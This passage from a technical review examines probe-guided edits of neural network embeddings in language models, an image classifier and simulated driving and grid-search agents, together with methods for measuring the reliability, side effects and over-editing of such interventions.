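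Tucker, Qian and Levy edited the embeddings towards each reading. They used distance probes, which predict how far apart two words are in the sentence's grammatical tree, and depth probes, which predict how deep a word is in the tree. Edits with a three-layer distance probe moved the word-filling model in the expected direction in many of its layers. Edits with depth probes had no consistent effect, although those probes were accurate. In the question-answering model, the answer depended more on which layer they edited than on which reading they edited towards, even though the probes recovered the intended tree from the edited embeddings. They concluded that this model may not use syntax, but said they could not prove it.

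A year later, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues found that edits made with dropout probes could change the question-answering model's answers. For "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", edits made with probes that had a dropout rate of 0.4 shifted the answer much more than edits made with ordinary probes. Depth probes, which had done little in the word-filling model, also had a large effect in the question-answering model. The researchers estimated R for the depth of each word in the tree at 2.1 nats in the word-filling model and 2.7 in the question-answering model, where each half of the embedding held nearly as much information about depth as the whole.

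Only part of the reversal is due to dropout. The 2022 study also used a smaller BERT, trained its probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30, and found its largest effect on a new set of questions. Even its ordinary distance probes had a small effect, which shrank when training stopped at 30 passes. But the study used the same models and questions for every probe, and in the depth-probe tests, every positive dropout rate gave larger effects than no dropout. Dropout also made the probes slightly worse at predicting grammar, as we would expect if ordinary probes had been relying on a copy of the grammatical information that the model doesn't use.

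The team then used edits to supply the right grammatical tree for 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?" This improved the model's answers without retraining.

Dropout didn't help with two other models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 and several stopping thresholds, and no edit changed the predicted probabilities by more than 1%.

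### What a failed edit can show

The question-answering model shows why such null results need caution. In 2021 the evidence suggested that the model didn't use syntax, but results with a different probe overturned that conclusion. A failed edit shows only that an edit of that size, made with that probe at that layer, didn't change the output. The policy may not use the property, it may read another copy of it, or the output may have had no room to change.

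The two inference models' predictions may have had too little room to change. Both models predicted "follows" for every ambiguous sentence pair. If a model gives an answer 99.9% probability, an edit can cut the odds in its favor tenfold and still lower that probability by less than one percentage point. On a second test, with pairs like "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced", one model was already right 99% of the time, so supplying the correct grammar could hardly improve its accuracy. The other always predicted "follows" and scored 50%. Because it had plenty of room to improve, its null result is stronger evidence that a model doesn't use grammar. The 99% model must be using something to tell the pairs apart, which may or may not resemble the trees that the probes predict.

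*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar limit. A linear probe on a language model identified with perfect accuracy whether statements were true, but small shifts along a truth direction had no systematic effect on the model's answers. The model gave no truthful answers in that setting before the shifts, so the test could only have detected an increase in truthfulness.

Researchers can make a null result more informative by checking that the test would have detected an effect. In a simulator, they can run the policy once with the car visible and once with it hidden, then replace the whole embedding in the second run with the one from the first. If the action doesn't change, the problem lies in the layer or the policy. If the action changes after this swap but not after an edit with the probe, the problem is more likely to be the probe.

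*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the second pattern in a recurrent network that solves Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read many facts about the task from the network's state. Interventions on the full state had large effects, but removing the probe's directions had about as little effect as removing random ones. For robot policies, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) includes the comparison in its definition of "steerability". It shifts the activations along w until the probe's output equals the value a changed scene would have, then measures how closely the result matches the true counterfactual.

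Han and colleagues tested their probe by adding an artificial trace of the final answer to the embeddings, and the probe found it even at a tenth of full strength. This shows that the probe can detect that signal, but the model's own encoding could take another form. They also tried to change answers by intervening, but these attempts failed their own validity checks, and the team drew no conclusion from them about what the model uses.

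An engineer can replace a probe that reads the wrong copy of a property, but can only fix a policy that doesn't use the property by retraining it.

### Linear or non-linear probes?

In the 2021 experiments, edits made with two- or three-layer distance probes changed the word-filling model's output more than edits made with linear ones. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) found that whether linear or non-linear edits work better depends on which of the model's layers is edited. The researchers edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They then used separately trained probes to measure how completely the edit changed that property and how little it changed another, and combined the two measures into a reliability score. Non-linear edits scored highest in layers 1 to 9, and a linear edit scored highest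 in layers 10 to 12.

One explanation is that a network's last step is linear, so whatever decides the output must be linearly readable by then, while earlier layers are followed by non-linear steps. In the last layer, edits with higher reliability scores generally had more effect on the verb the model chose. Canby and colleagues didn't test how edits to earlier layers affected the model's behavior, so their evidence for using non-linear probes there comes from other probes.

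The objection to a strong probe is that it may learn to compute the property itself. Researchers disagree about how much this matters when the aim is to find out what a network represents, and some argue from information theory that a stronger probe is always preferable. Tucker, Qian and Levy thought edits could help settle the disagreement, because edits made with a probe that had only learned to parse sentences would not affect the model's output.

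That test isn't conclusive for an agent. Suppose a policy represents another car's position and speed but never combines them, and a strong probe calculates "on a collision course" from the two. When a person reports a collision course, the edit alters the represented position or speed so that the probe's output matches the report. The action may well change, since the policy uses both, but only because the policy now has a false position or speed. A change in the action is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless it is the change that a real collision course would have produced.

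This suggests that an engineer could start with a linear probe in layers near the output and a small non-linear probe in earlier layers. The engineer could then choose between them by comparing how edits made with each probe change the agent's actions in situations where the right response is known.

### Editing through the model's own output

If the trouble is that the probe and the policy may use different directions, one remedy is to do without the probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, do this for language models with a method called Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI). The user names the word the model would have produced, such as "is", and the word it should produce, such as "are". HDMI then shifts the embedding along the gradient of

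score("are") − score("is")

Both terms matter because raising the score of "are" alone can raise the score of "is" even more if similar directions raise both scores. In a test on one language model, leaving out the second term cut the completeness of the edit from 0.94 to 0.74.

By default, HDMI edits the final layer, where the gradient is the difference between the two words' output weights. On natural sentences that test subject-verb agreement, it scored 0.87 for reliability in Llama-3-8B, against 0.77 for the best probe-based method. But on one type of sentence in the same model, it scored 0.63, while a probe-guided edit reached 0.96. Khorasani and colleagues judged the edits only by whether separate probes detected the new property, not by the text the model then produced.

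In the driving example, z = (1, −2) and v = (2, −1), and the edit with the probe left the score at 4. An edit in the style of HDMI moves z directly against v. A shift of (−2, 1) gives z' = (−1, −1) and a score of −1, so the car stops. But the probe's logit is still −3, so the probe still classifies the embedding as "no car nearby".

HDMI also requires someone to specify the right output in advance. This is easy for verbs, because a plural subject takes a plural verb. In the obstacle grid, the person may not know the right move. If HDMI accepted sets of outputs, a person who sees an obstacle above the agent could rule out "up" and leave the policy to choose among the other moves. This would help only a little, because it covers just the next step, and the policy would still choose its route without information about the obstacle.

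It helps even less with the agent that has to be found. That agent can't move, and its useful output is a message to its teammate in a code that the two developed during training. A person may know exactly where the agent is but not what message it should send. If the person knows the right action, overriding the policy is simpler than editing its last layer.

The gradient that HDMI follows is still useful for checking a probe. In a simulator the right action is often known, so engineers can calculate v at layer k for many situations and compare it with the direction in which the probe would move the embedding. They can then find out whether the overlap is near zero or has the wrong sign before anyone relies on the probe in traffic.

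## What did the experiments on classifiers and simulated agents find?

*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* describes tests on an image classifier, cars at a simulated intersection, and two agents that have to meet on a grid. In the two simulations, the researchers hid or falsified part of what an agent observes, then edited its internal representation to compensate. The classifier received intact images, so the edits had to correct the network's own mistakes.

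For each setting, the researchers trained five networks or teams from scratch, then trained probes with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. A program looked up the true value of the property and supplied it as the target, without human involvement.

### The image classifier

CIFAR-10, a dataset by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, has 60,000 color images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Six are animals (birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses) and four are vehicles (airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks). Tucker and colleagues followed PyTorch's *Training a Classifier* (2017), a beginners' tutorial on training a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. The tutorial's network gets 54% of the test images right after two passes through the training data. Theirs got about 51% of 1,000 test images right, which left many mistakes to correct.

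A probe on the third layer predicted "animal" or "vehicle". For each test image, the program supplied the correct category, and the edit shifted the embedding towards it. With linear probes and 600 gradient steps per edit, accuracy rose to 53% without dropout and to 54% with it. Two-layer probes did much better than linear ones, and three-layer probes helped less than two-layer ones.

The rise from 51% to 54% is a net gain of 30 right answers on 1,000 images. Although every image came with a correct hint about its category, the hint could help only when the network had confused an animal with a vehicle, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. In the tutorial's example batch of four images, the network makes two mistakes, labeling a ship as a truck and an airplane as a ship, and the hint "vehicle" would correct neither.

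Better networks rarely confuse the two categories. The CIFAR-10 network in *B-CNN* (2017) has separate outputs for category and class, and it gets the category wrong for 4% of images and the class wrong for 18%. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) found a similar gap on a larger set of photographs, with error rates of 3% for ten broad groups and 29% for the 253 classes within them.

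If a fifth of the 2022 classifier's errors confused animals with vehicles, giving it the correct category could fix its answers for at most 10% of all images. The real limit could be higher, because a weak network may confuse the two categories more often, or lower, because the network may still choose the wrong animal. By this rough estimate, the linear probes achieved less than a third of the possible gain.

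### Ruling out classes instead

A much simpler method uses the same hint. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a dog a 30% probability of being a truck, 25% of being a dog and 20% of being a cat. If somebody reports an animal, we can rule out the four vehicle classes and take the most probable class that remains, which is "dog". This requires no probe, gradient steps or access to the hidden layers.

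If the reported category is correct, striking out the classes outside it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the class with the highest of all ten scores also has the highest score in its category. An edit might, because it changes the embedding from which the network calculates all ten scores. But an edit could also correct mistakes that striking out classes can't, for example if shifting the embedding towards "animal" happened to raise the score for "dog" above the score for "cat". Tucker and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so their result shows that an edit can make use of the category, but not that editing is a good way to improve a classifier.

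Striking out classes is a special case of a method from Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. When a person reports i, they calculate the probability of class j as

φ_ij·m_j / Σ_k φ_ik·m_k

Here m_j is the network's probability for class j, adjusted for overconfidence, and φ_ij is the probability that the person reports i when the true class is j. If the report is "animal" and such reports are always right, φ is 1 for the six animal classes and 0 for the four vehicle classes. The formula then sets the vehicle probabilities to 0 and rescales the animal probabilities to sum to 1.

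When real people labeled CIFAR-10 images, their error rate was 4.6%, compared with 6.1% for one network and 2.9% for the combination of the two. We can't compare this gain with the one from editing, because these people named one of the ten classes, which is far more informative than a category, and the network was much better than the tutorial's. But the combination method allows for human error and can work with as few as ten labeled examples.

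When people can be wrong, the network's confidence affects how much their reports count. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) varied that confidence in a similar test and found that the best-calibrated network doesn't necessarily give the best combination. If the reported category is certain to be right, rescaling the network's confidence makes no difference, because the classes stay in the same order.

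### The intersection

The driving simulation comes from *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018), in which cars can't see each other and have to exchange messages to avoid collisions. In the version Tucker and colleagues used, each car can see the eight cells around it. Up to five cars drive at a time, earning a reward for crossing safely and nothing for colliding. The researchers trained them for 3,000 episodes with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to higher rewards. After training, the cars collided less than 1% of the time.

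The three-layer probe used the policy's second layer to predict whether another car was also next to the intersection. In the test, the researchers blinded one of two cars by removing nearby cars from all its observations. Both cars then entered the intersection at once in 14% of trials. The rate probably stayed this low because cars often arrive at different times and the other car could still see.

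Editing the blinded car's internal representation at every timestep, with 50 gradient steps per edit, brought the median success rate of the five teams above 99% for every dropout rate from 0 to 0.8. At a dropout rate of 0.9, the success rate was 94%. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the probe fails to learn the property with so much masking.

This is nearly a full recovery, but on an easy task. The paper calls the intersection a simple case, in which the supplied fact and the expected behavior are clearly related. An override that stops the car whenever someone reports another car might prevent as many collisions, but it could also leave two cars waiting for each other. A trained policy may have learned which car should go first. The paper reports collisions but not crossing times, so an edited car that waited too often would still have scored well.

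The test also can't show whether the probe detected the other car or only an upcoming stop, since edits with either kind of probe would prevent collisions. The second layer may be very late in this network, which has three layers according to the main text and four according to the appendix.

The evaluation covered 100 episodes. If that means 100 for each team, a median above 99% implies that the middle team had no collisions. A team with a true collision rate of 3% would still have no collisions in 100 episodes about 5% of the time. The median also doesn't show how the two worst teams did.

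### A parent that has to find a child

The last setting is the obstacle grid from the earlier examples. A "parent" has 20 timesteps to reach a stationary "child" on a 5 × 5 grid, where each cell has a 10% chance of containing an obstacle. The parent observes its own location and the cells around it at every timestep, but the child observes only its own location, and only at the first timestep. Both receive a reward of 1 if the parent ends the episode at the child's location and 0 otherwise. If the parent hits an obstacle, it can't move again in that episode.

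Tucker and colleagues adapted this from a game by Singh and colleagues in which predators search for stationary prey. When the prey in that game earned a reward for as long as it stayed free, it learned not to send messages. The child has the opposite incentive, because it knows where it is and the parent doesn't.

Both agents use the architecture that Singh and colleagues designed, called IC3Net. At each timestep, the child's hidden state becomes a message u_t, which enters the parent's LSTM along with the parent's own observation x_t:

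u_t = g_t·C·h_t(child)

new state of parent = LSTM(e(x_t) + u_t, old state of parent)

C is a matrix of trained weights, e is a small network that turns the observation into a vector, and g_t is 1 if the child sends its message and 0 if it stays silent. The parent's "state" is its hidden state and cell state together.

The message is therefore the child's entire hidden state multiplied by a matrix. Editing the hidden state at one timestep changes the message the parent receives at the next, and so changes where the parent goes. The person only has to name the child's location. They don't need to know how the two agents encode it, which may differ between teams.

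The gate g_t also depends on the child's hidden state, so an edit could in principle stop the child from communicating. Singh and colleagues recommend fixing the gate at 1 for cooperative tasks, but the 2022 paper doesn't report whether its agents' gates were fixed.

After training, all five teams succeeded in every episode. The researchers then tested three kinds of failure, always with the parent starting in the lower left corner and the child in the upper right.

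In the lost child experiment, the program replaced the child's observation of its own location with the upper left corner. The parent never found the child without edits, but found it in up to nearly 80% of episodes when the researchers edited the child's hidden and cell states towards the true location. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the child can't move and the person could not have produced the result by overriding the child's action.

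In the blindfolded parent experiment, the program hid all obstacles from the parent, and about half of the episodes ended in a collision. We would expect this rate from a parent that takes a shortest route and ignores obstacles, because the route passes through seven cells between the two corners and the chance that all seven are free is 0.9⁷, or 48%. The probes predicted which of the eight surrounding cells contained obstacles, and edits towards the true pattern reduced collisions.

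When both failures were present, no episode succeeded without edits. Editing both agents raised the success rate to up to 72%. The rate would also be 72% if the parent went to the right corner in 80% of episodes and independently avoided the obstacles in 90%, so the two edits don't seem to have interfered with each other much.

### Longer edits and higher dropout rates

Tucker and colleagues varied the dropout rate in every setting, and in most of them also how long they edited:

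| Setting | Gradient steps per edit | Timesteps with edits | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 200 to 600, more was better | does not apply | helped, most clearly at 600 steps |
| Intersection | 50 | all | no clear effect up to 0.8, harmful at 0.9 |
| Lost child | not reported | first one to first five, more was better | low rates harmful in brief edits, rates above 0.5 helpful |
| Blindfolded parent | 50 to 250, more was better | not reported | rates of 0.5 to 0.8 often better than none |
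| Both failures | more was better | not reported | high rates best, peak at 0.7 |

The extra gain from allowing 600 steps instead of 400 shows that many edits of the classifier had not reached the stopping threshold for the probe's loss by step 400. Some edits may need more than 600 steps too, so 600 may not be the best limit.

More editing can also make a model's answers worse. When Tucker, Eisape and colleagues supplied the question-answering version of BERT with correct grammar, higher dropout rates and lower losses usually improved the answers more. But with the highest dropout rates, the answers got worse at the lowest losses. The researchers suspected that these edits had produced embeddings unlike any the model normally computes, but did not test this.

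In the lost-child setting, editing for more timesteps probably helps because the child sends a message at every timestep. If a brief edit leaves traces of the wrong location in the child's memory, later messages may send the parent back to the wrong corner. The choice of corners also means that a late correction wastes unusually little time. The parent needs eight moves to get from the lower left to the upper right, even if it goes through the upper left corner. A parent that first heads for the wrong corner may therefore lose no time, and it has 12 timesteps to spare in any case. Late edits might have helped less if the false location had been in the opposite direction from the true one.

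When the edits here covered only the first one or two timesteps, low dropout rates made the results worse than no dropout, while rates above 0.5 made them better. At a rate of 0.9, editing only the first two timesteps gave a success rate of nearly 80%. If dropout simply spread the edit over more copies of the property, low rates should help slightly. Tucker and colleagues call the pattern surprising and don't explain it. It may be partly due to chance, since the results come from only five teams and one pair of corners.

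The best dropout rate also depends on the task. A rate of 0.9 worked well for the lost child but badly at the intersection, so an engineer would have to choose the rate by simulating failures of the particular agent. The more recent *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes vectors from trained probes directly into a game-playing agent's cell state, and varies the strength of the edit and the number of board squares it covers.

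### Limits of the design

In the experiments, a program did all the reporting, although the paper's discussion states that "humans were able to interact with agents" whose communication they didn't understand. The program was never late or wrong. At the intersection it supplied a value at every timestep, even when no other car was near, and for the blindfolded parent it supplied eight values at a time. A person might report one obstacle and say nothing about the other seven cells. The experiments don't show how well an edit works with such a partial report, or how quickly the success rate falls when some reports are false.

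The lost-child result is hard to generalize because the starting positions are fixed. The child never observes the obstacles, so a given team's child always has the same embedding at the first timestep, and a given probe always edits it in the same way. Repeating the episode with new obstacles tests the parent's route again but hardly tests the edit. The researchers trained probes five times for each of the five teams, giving 25 combinations. A success rate of 80% could mean that every combination works most of the time, or that 20 nearly always work and five nearly always fail. The difference matters to an engineer with one agent and one probe, but the paper doesn't break the results down by combination. Tests with random positions would also show whether edits can move the child's reported location to any of the other cells.

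Five teams are enough to establish the largest effects, such as the rise from 0% to nearly 80%. The differences between dropout rates are much smaller, and a change with no average effect would still appear to help all five teams about once in 32 comparisons. Training more probes for the same team shows how much probes vary, but not how other teams would respond.

The researchers did not compare editing with correcting the observations, although their program had altered the observations itself and could have restored them. Restoring them would presumably have brought the lost-child teams back to 100%, 20 percentage points higher than editing did. Editing would be most useful when a person knows one fact about the scene but nobody can reconstruct what the sensor should have recorded. None of the simulations resembled that situation, because the original input could always be restored.

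The experiments also lacked a control edit that should fail, such as one of the same size made with a probe trained on shuffled labels. This omission matters most at the intersection, where almost any disturbance that made the blinded car stop more often would have prevented collisions. It matters less for the lost child, since a meaningless edit is unlikely to lead the parent to the right corner so often.

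More recently, *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used shuffled labels to check probes on language-model agents that either ask for clarification or act. The probes predicted almost perfectly whether an agent would ask or act, but on one family of models, a classifier that used only information in the prompt did nearly as well. The study therefore relies on the effects of intervening in the network, which the 2022 experiments also measured.

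A further test could identify the cause of the remaining failures in the lost-child setting. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) replaced the message between two trained agents while holding everything else fixed, which changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average. Researchers could similarly run the child once with its true location, record its messages and pass them to the parent in place of those the child sends after its representation is edited. If the parent then always succeeded, the edits must have been producing the wrong messages. If it still failed, the parent would be the cause.

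All these networks are small, and each does a single job. The intersection policy turns 128 activations into a choice between two actions, so an edit could change much of the embedding without any visible effect. The researchers measured only whether the agents succeeded at their task, not whether the edits left other properties unchanged.

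## What else does an edit change?

The embedding that encodes "car nearby" may also encode the agent's speed, the lighting and the route ahead. An edit that moves the probe's output to the target value can alter any of these. It can also produce an embedding that the policy would never compute from a real observation and that its later layers never learned to respond to.

### The probe's direction and the property's direction

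Suppose a nearby car raises one activation, z₁, and glare from the sun raises both z₁ and a second activation, z₂. The average embedding is μ₀ = (0, 0) without a car and μ₁ = (1, 0) with one, so on average a car raises z₁ by 1 and does not change z₂. Around these averages, each activation has a variance of 1, and the glare gives them a covariance of 0.8.

If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate linear probe has the weights

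w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

which here come to about (2.78, −2.22). The negative weight helps the probe predict. A high z₁ can mean a car or glare, so the probe uses z₂ to estimate the glare and subtracts it. With equal numbers of examples from each class, this raises accuracy to 80%, from the 69% that z₁ alone allows.

The probe's logit averages −1.39 without a car and +1.39 with one. The smallest edit from the first value to the second ends at (0.61, −0.49). The probe now gives the right reading, but because of its weight on z₂, the edit has also lowered z₂, whose average is the same with or without a car.

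A policy that slows down for both cars and glare could have an action score of 0.5 − z₁ − z₂, where a positive score means "go". A real car would lower the score from 0.5 to −0.5. The edit adds a car but removes some glare, so the score falls only to 0.38 and the agent keeps driving. The table compares this edit with one along the difference between the two averages. It also shows both edits at a logit of 6.91, equivalent to the 99.9% probability implied by the 2022 stopping threshold.

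| Edit from (0, 0) | Probe's logit | Edited embedding | Distance from (1, 0) | Action score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.39 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | go |
| Along w | 1.39 | (0.61, −0.49) | 0.62 | 0.38 | go |
| Along the mean difference | 1.39 | (1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | stop |
| Along w | 6.91 | (1.82, −1.46) | 1.67 | 0.14 | go |
| Along the mean difference | 6.91 | (2.99, 0) | 1.99 | −2.49 | stop |

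Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when interpreting models that decode brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before deciding which tissue to remove. A decoder's weights can mislead the surgeon, because a sensor that records only noise may get a large weight if it helps cancel the same noise in another sensor.

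Their solution is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the recorded data. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, which used this method to find the brain areas that contributed to a speech decoder, gives the formula. For a single probe it reduces to

a = Σ_x w/(wᵀΣ_x w)

where Σ_x is the covariance of all the embeddings, with both classes pooled, and the denominator is the variance of the probe's logit. An edit of (ℓ' − ℓ)·a then replaces the earlier formula, (ℓ' − ℓ)·w/‖w‖². In the example, a = (0.36, 0), and the edit from −1.39 to 1.39 is (1, 0), exactly the mean difference.

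This edit is longer than the one along w, at 1 unit instead of 0.78. But if we measure each step relative to the natural variation in its direction, the mean difference is the shortest route to the target. Within each class, the embeddings vary widely along (1, 1), where glare raises both activations, and very little along (1, −1), with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. An edit along w moves almost entirely along (1, −1).

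### Completeness and selectivity

To measure side effects, Canby and colleagues train separate validation probes on different data than they used for the probes that guide the edits. Completeness is how fully the embedding takes on the new value of the target property. For a yes-or-no property, it equals the probability that the validation probe gives to the target value after the edit.

Selectivity compares a validation probe's predictions for some other property before and after the edit:

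selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before)/m

Here δ is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has moved from one value to another, and m is the most that could have moved. If an edit for "car nearby" lowers the probability of "wet road" from 90% to 60%, then 0.3 has moved out of a possible 0.9, and the selectivity is 0.67. Selectivity is not enough by itself, because an edit that did nothing would get a perfect score. Reliability is therefore the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low.

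In the BERT experiment on singular and plural subjects, the other property was the number of a noun between the subject and the verb, such as "keys" in "The boy with the keys". Khorasani and colleagues ran the same test on Llama-3-8B. Each cell below gives completeness and then selectivity for edits to the last layer:

| Edit | What it does | BERT | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | moves the embedding across the boundaries of several linear classifiers | 1.00, 0.72 | 0.95, 0.65 |
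| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | takes one step along a probe's gradient, equally far in every activation | 0.89, 0.40 | 0.58, 0.33 |
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | takes many smaller steps of this kind, with a limit on each activation | 0.73, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.41 |
| INLP (iterative nullspace projection) | removes the directions that linear classifiers use | 0.33, 0.78 | not tested |
| HDMI | follows the model's own scores for the two verb forms | not tested | 0.94, 0.81 |

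AlterRep and HDMI did well on both measures. INLP had good selectivity but low completeness, perhaps because it tries to leave the property without any value. A sentence about "boy" has a natural counterpart about "boys", but no English sentence has a subject with no number, so there is no natural example for the validation probes to compare with the result. Reports such as "car nearby" set a value, so they avoid this problem.

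The low selectivity of FGSM and PGD may not carry over to the 2022 agents' edits, although those also followed a non-linear probe's gradient. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so an activation that barely affects the probe moves as far as one that decides its prediction. At its best setting for BERT's last layer, FGSM moved each of the 768 activations by 0.112, a total distance of about 3.1. The agents' edits moved each activation in proportion to its gradient, which may disturb less, but neither study tested this. FGSM and PGD are also among the non-linear edits that scored highest in BERT's earlier layers, and their reliability in the fourth layer was higher than that of any method in any other layer.

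The ranking also depends on the model and the sentences. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, AlterRep's selectivity fell to 0.32. FGSM's selectivity was nearly perfect there, but its completeness was only 0.44. In Llama, on the sentence type where HDMI's reliability was only 0.63, its completeness was perfect but its selectivity was 0.47.

Stronger edits generally increased completeness and reduced selectivity. In BERT, FGSM and PGD changed the model's choice of verb most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. A large effect on behavior can therefore come partly from damage to other properties. Davies and Khakzar (2024) describe this in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* as a general difficulty with powerful edits, because researchers can't easily tell whether a change in behavior came from the target property or from collateral damage.

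Correlations in the probe's training data can also cause side effects. In Canby and colleagues' test sentences, the subject was singular about 76% of the time when the intervening noun was singular, and about 56% when that noun was plural. A probe trained on such sentences can use one noun's number as a clue to the other's, and its edits will then change both. The researchers left these correlations in the data for the editing probes because engineers often can't remove them. For the validation probes, they discarded sentences until the two properties were independent. A driving dataset in which most nearby cars appear on busy streets would cause the same problem.

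Selectivity scores cover only the properties someone chose to measure. Validation probes are trained only on natural embeddings, so their readings become less reliable as an edit moves the representation further from those embeddings.

### Signs of over-editing

An edit in the right direction can still go too far. In the glare example, the probe assigns a probability of 99.9% or more to only about one in 2,000 natural "car nearby" embeddings. Both edits to that target end further from (1, 0) than the unedited embedding was. An edit can even produce an impossible embedding. If z₂ were the output of a ReLU unit, which is never negative, no observation could produce a value of −0.49.

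The drop in BERT's question-answering performance at the highest dropout rates and lowest losses may be an example from a real network. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues suspected that unnatural embeddings caused the drop. That would fit with their finding that dropout made the probes less accurate, because a less accurate probe rarely gives a very low loss on natural embeddings, so an edit has to move the embedding further to reach a very low loss. But performance may also have dropped because high dropout spread the edits over activations that held other information. Measuring how far the edited embeddings were from natural ones would help to separate these explanations.

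Dropout can also make an edit more natural, because the edit then changes every copy of a fact. If it changed only some copies, they would be inconsistent in a way that no observation would cause.

Raising the weight λ in the edit objective has a similar effect to lowering the stopping threshold. In the tests by Laguna and colleagues, predictions kept improving as λ rose well past the point where many edited embeddings left the natural region. The benefit of correct information evidently outweighed any harm from unusual embeddings.

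Their plot of the edited embeddings may understate this shift, since it shows only the two directions in which the embeddings varied most. In the glare example, a plot along (1, 1) alone would hardly show the edit along w, because almost all of that edit is along (1, −1).

### Remedies and their costs

A distance penalty limits the size of an edit, but the probe's output may then still disagree with the person's report. With a linear probe and the usual Euclidean distance, the penalty also leaves the edit's direction unchanged, so the edit still lowers z₂, but by less. Measuring distance relative to natural variation would correct the direction, but engineers would have to estimate the covariance matrix, which has 8,256 separate entries for an embedding of 128 activations.

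The choice of distance can greatly affect how well an edit works. Laguna and colleagues also tried cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. For networks without special training, this made edits visibly less effective on synthetic data and animal photographs. On the photographs, these networks' predictions were slightly worse with the edits than without them. The researchers suggest choosing a distance that suits the network's embeddings.

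Stopping the edit earlier takes no extra computation. Engineers can run the probe on natural embeddings that have the target value and use their typical loss as the stopping threshold. In the example, the average "car nearby" embedding has a loss of 0.22, more than 200 times the threshold of 0.001. An edit that stops at 0.22 is less likely to leave the natural region, but it may be too weak to change the action, as the second row of the first table shows.

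Finding the mean-difference direction requires only the average representation of each class, not a probe. However, the mean difference also includes everything else that differs between the classes. If nearby cars appear mostly on busy streets in the data, an edit that adds a car will also add some features of a busy street. Comparing the same scene with and without a car avoids this, but producing such pairs usually requires a simulator.

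The mean difference can also miss a property. In the earlier example, "car nearby" holds when one of two activations is high and the other is low, so both classes can have the same average, (0, 0). The mean difference is then zero and gives no direction for the edit, but a non-linear probe can still guide it.

### Following a curve of natural embeddings

When a property has many values, the natural embeddings may lie along a curve, and a straight edit between two of them can pass through a region that the model never uses. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, demonstrated this with Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.)

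They averaged the activations in one layer over all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day, and fitted a smooth curve through the points in a space reduced to 64 dimensions. The days formed a loop in calendar order. The researchers then compared two ways of moving from one day's point h₀ to another's, h₁, as t goes from 0 to 1:

straight path: (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

curved path: s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

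Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two days along the curve, and s maps a position to the corresponding activations. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight path from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22% of the radius from the center, and no day would be close to it.

At each of 50 points along a path, the researchers put those activations into the model and recorded the probabilities of its answers. On the curved path, probability shifted steadily from each day to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, including some for other tasks, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single answer in the sequence.

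Distance along the curve also matched the model's normal behavior more closely than straight-line distance did. For pairs of days, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with the distance between the model's natural answer distributions, measured along a curve fitted to those distributions. The correlation for straight-line distance was 0.89. For questions about people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 along the curve and 0.36 in a straight line.

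However, the two paths have the same endpoints, so for a yes-or-no property, following the curve doesn't improve an edit that goes all the way from one class average to the other. The curve helps when the target is between known values or when an edit stops partway, so it could matter for a graded property such as the distance to another car.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) compares its curved edits with straight ones on artificial data with adjustable curvature. The curved edits' advantage grew with the curvature. At a fixed curvature, the difference between the two methods grew with the strength of the edit, because stronger edits pushed points further off the surface. Small edits on a gently curved surface may therefore not need the curved method.

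Fitting a curve requires labeled examples for enough values of the property to determine the curve's shape. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reduces the need for labels by learning the manifold of activations from unlabeled data with an autoencoder, though it still checks the model's outputs against a curve through labeled averages. Replacing an agent's whole embedding with a point on the curve would erase whatever else the embedding held, such as the agent's goal. Adding only the difference between two points on the curve might preserve that information, but could move the embedding out of the natural region again.

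### Comparing an edit with the true observation

When a sensor fails in a simulator, engineers can check an edit directly, because they know what the sensor should have recorded. They pass the true observation through the first k layers of the same policy and compare the resulting embedding, z_true, with the edited embedding, z'. With a good edit, z' is closer to z_true than the corrupted embedding was. In the glare example, the edit along w to a logit of 1.39 reduces the distance to z_true from 1 to 0.62. The edit to 6.91 increases it to 1.67, even though the probe assigns a probability of about 0.999 to a car being nearby.

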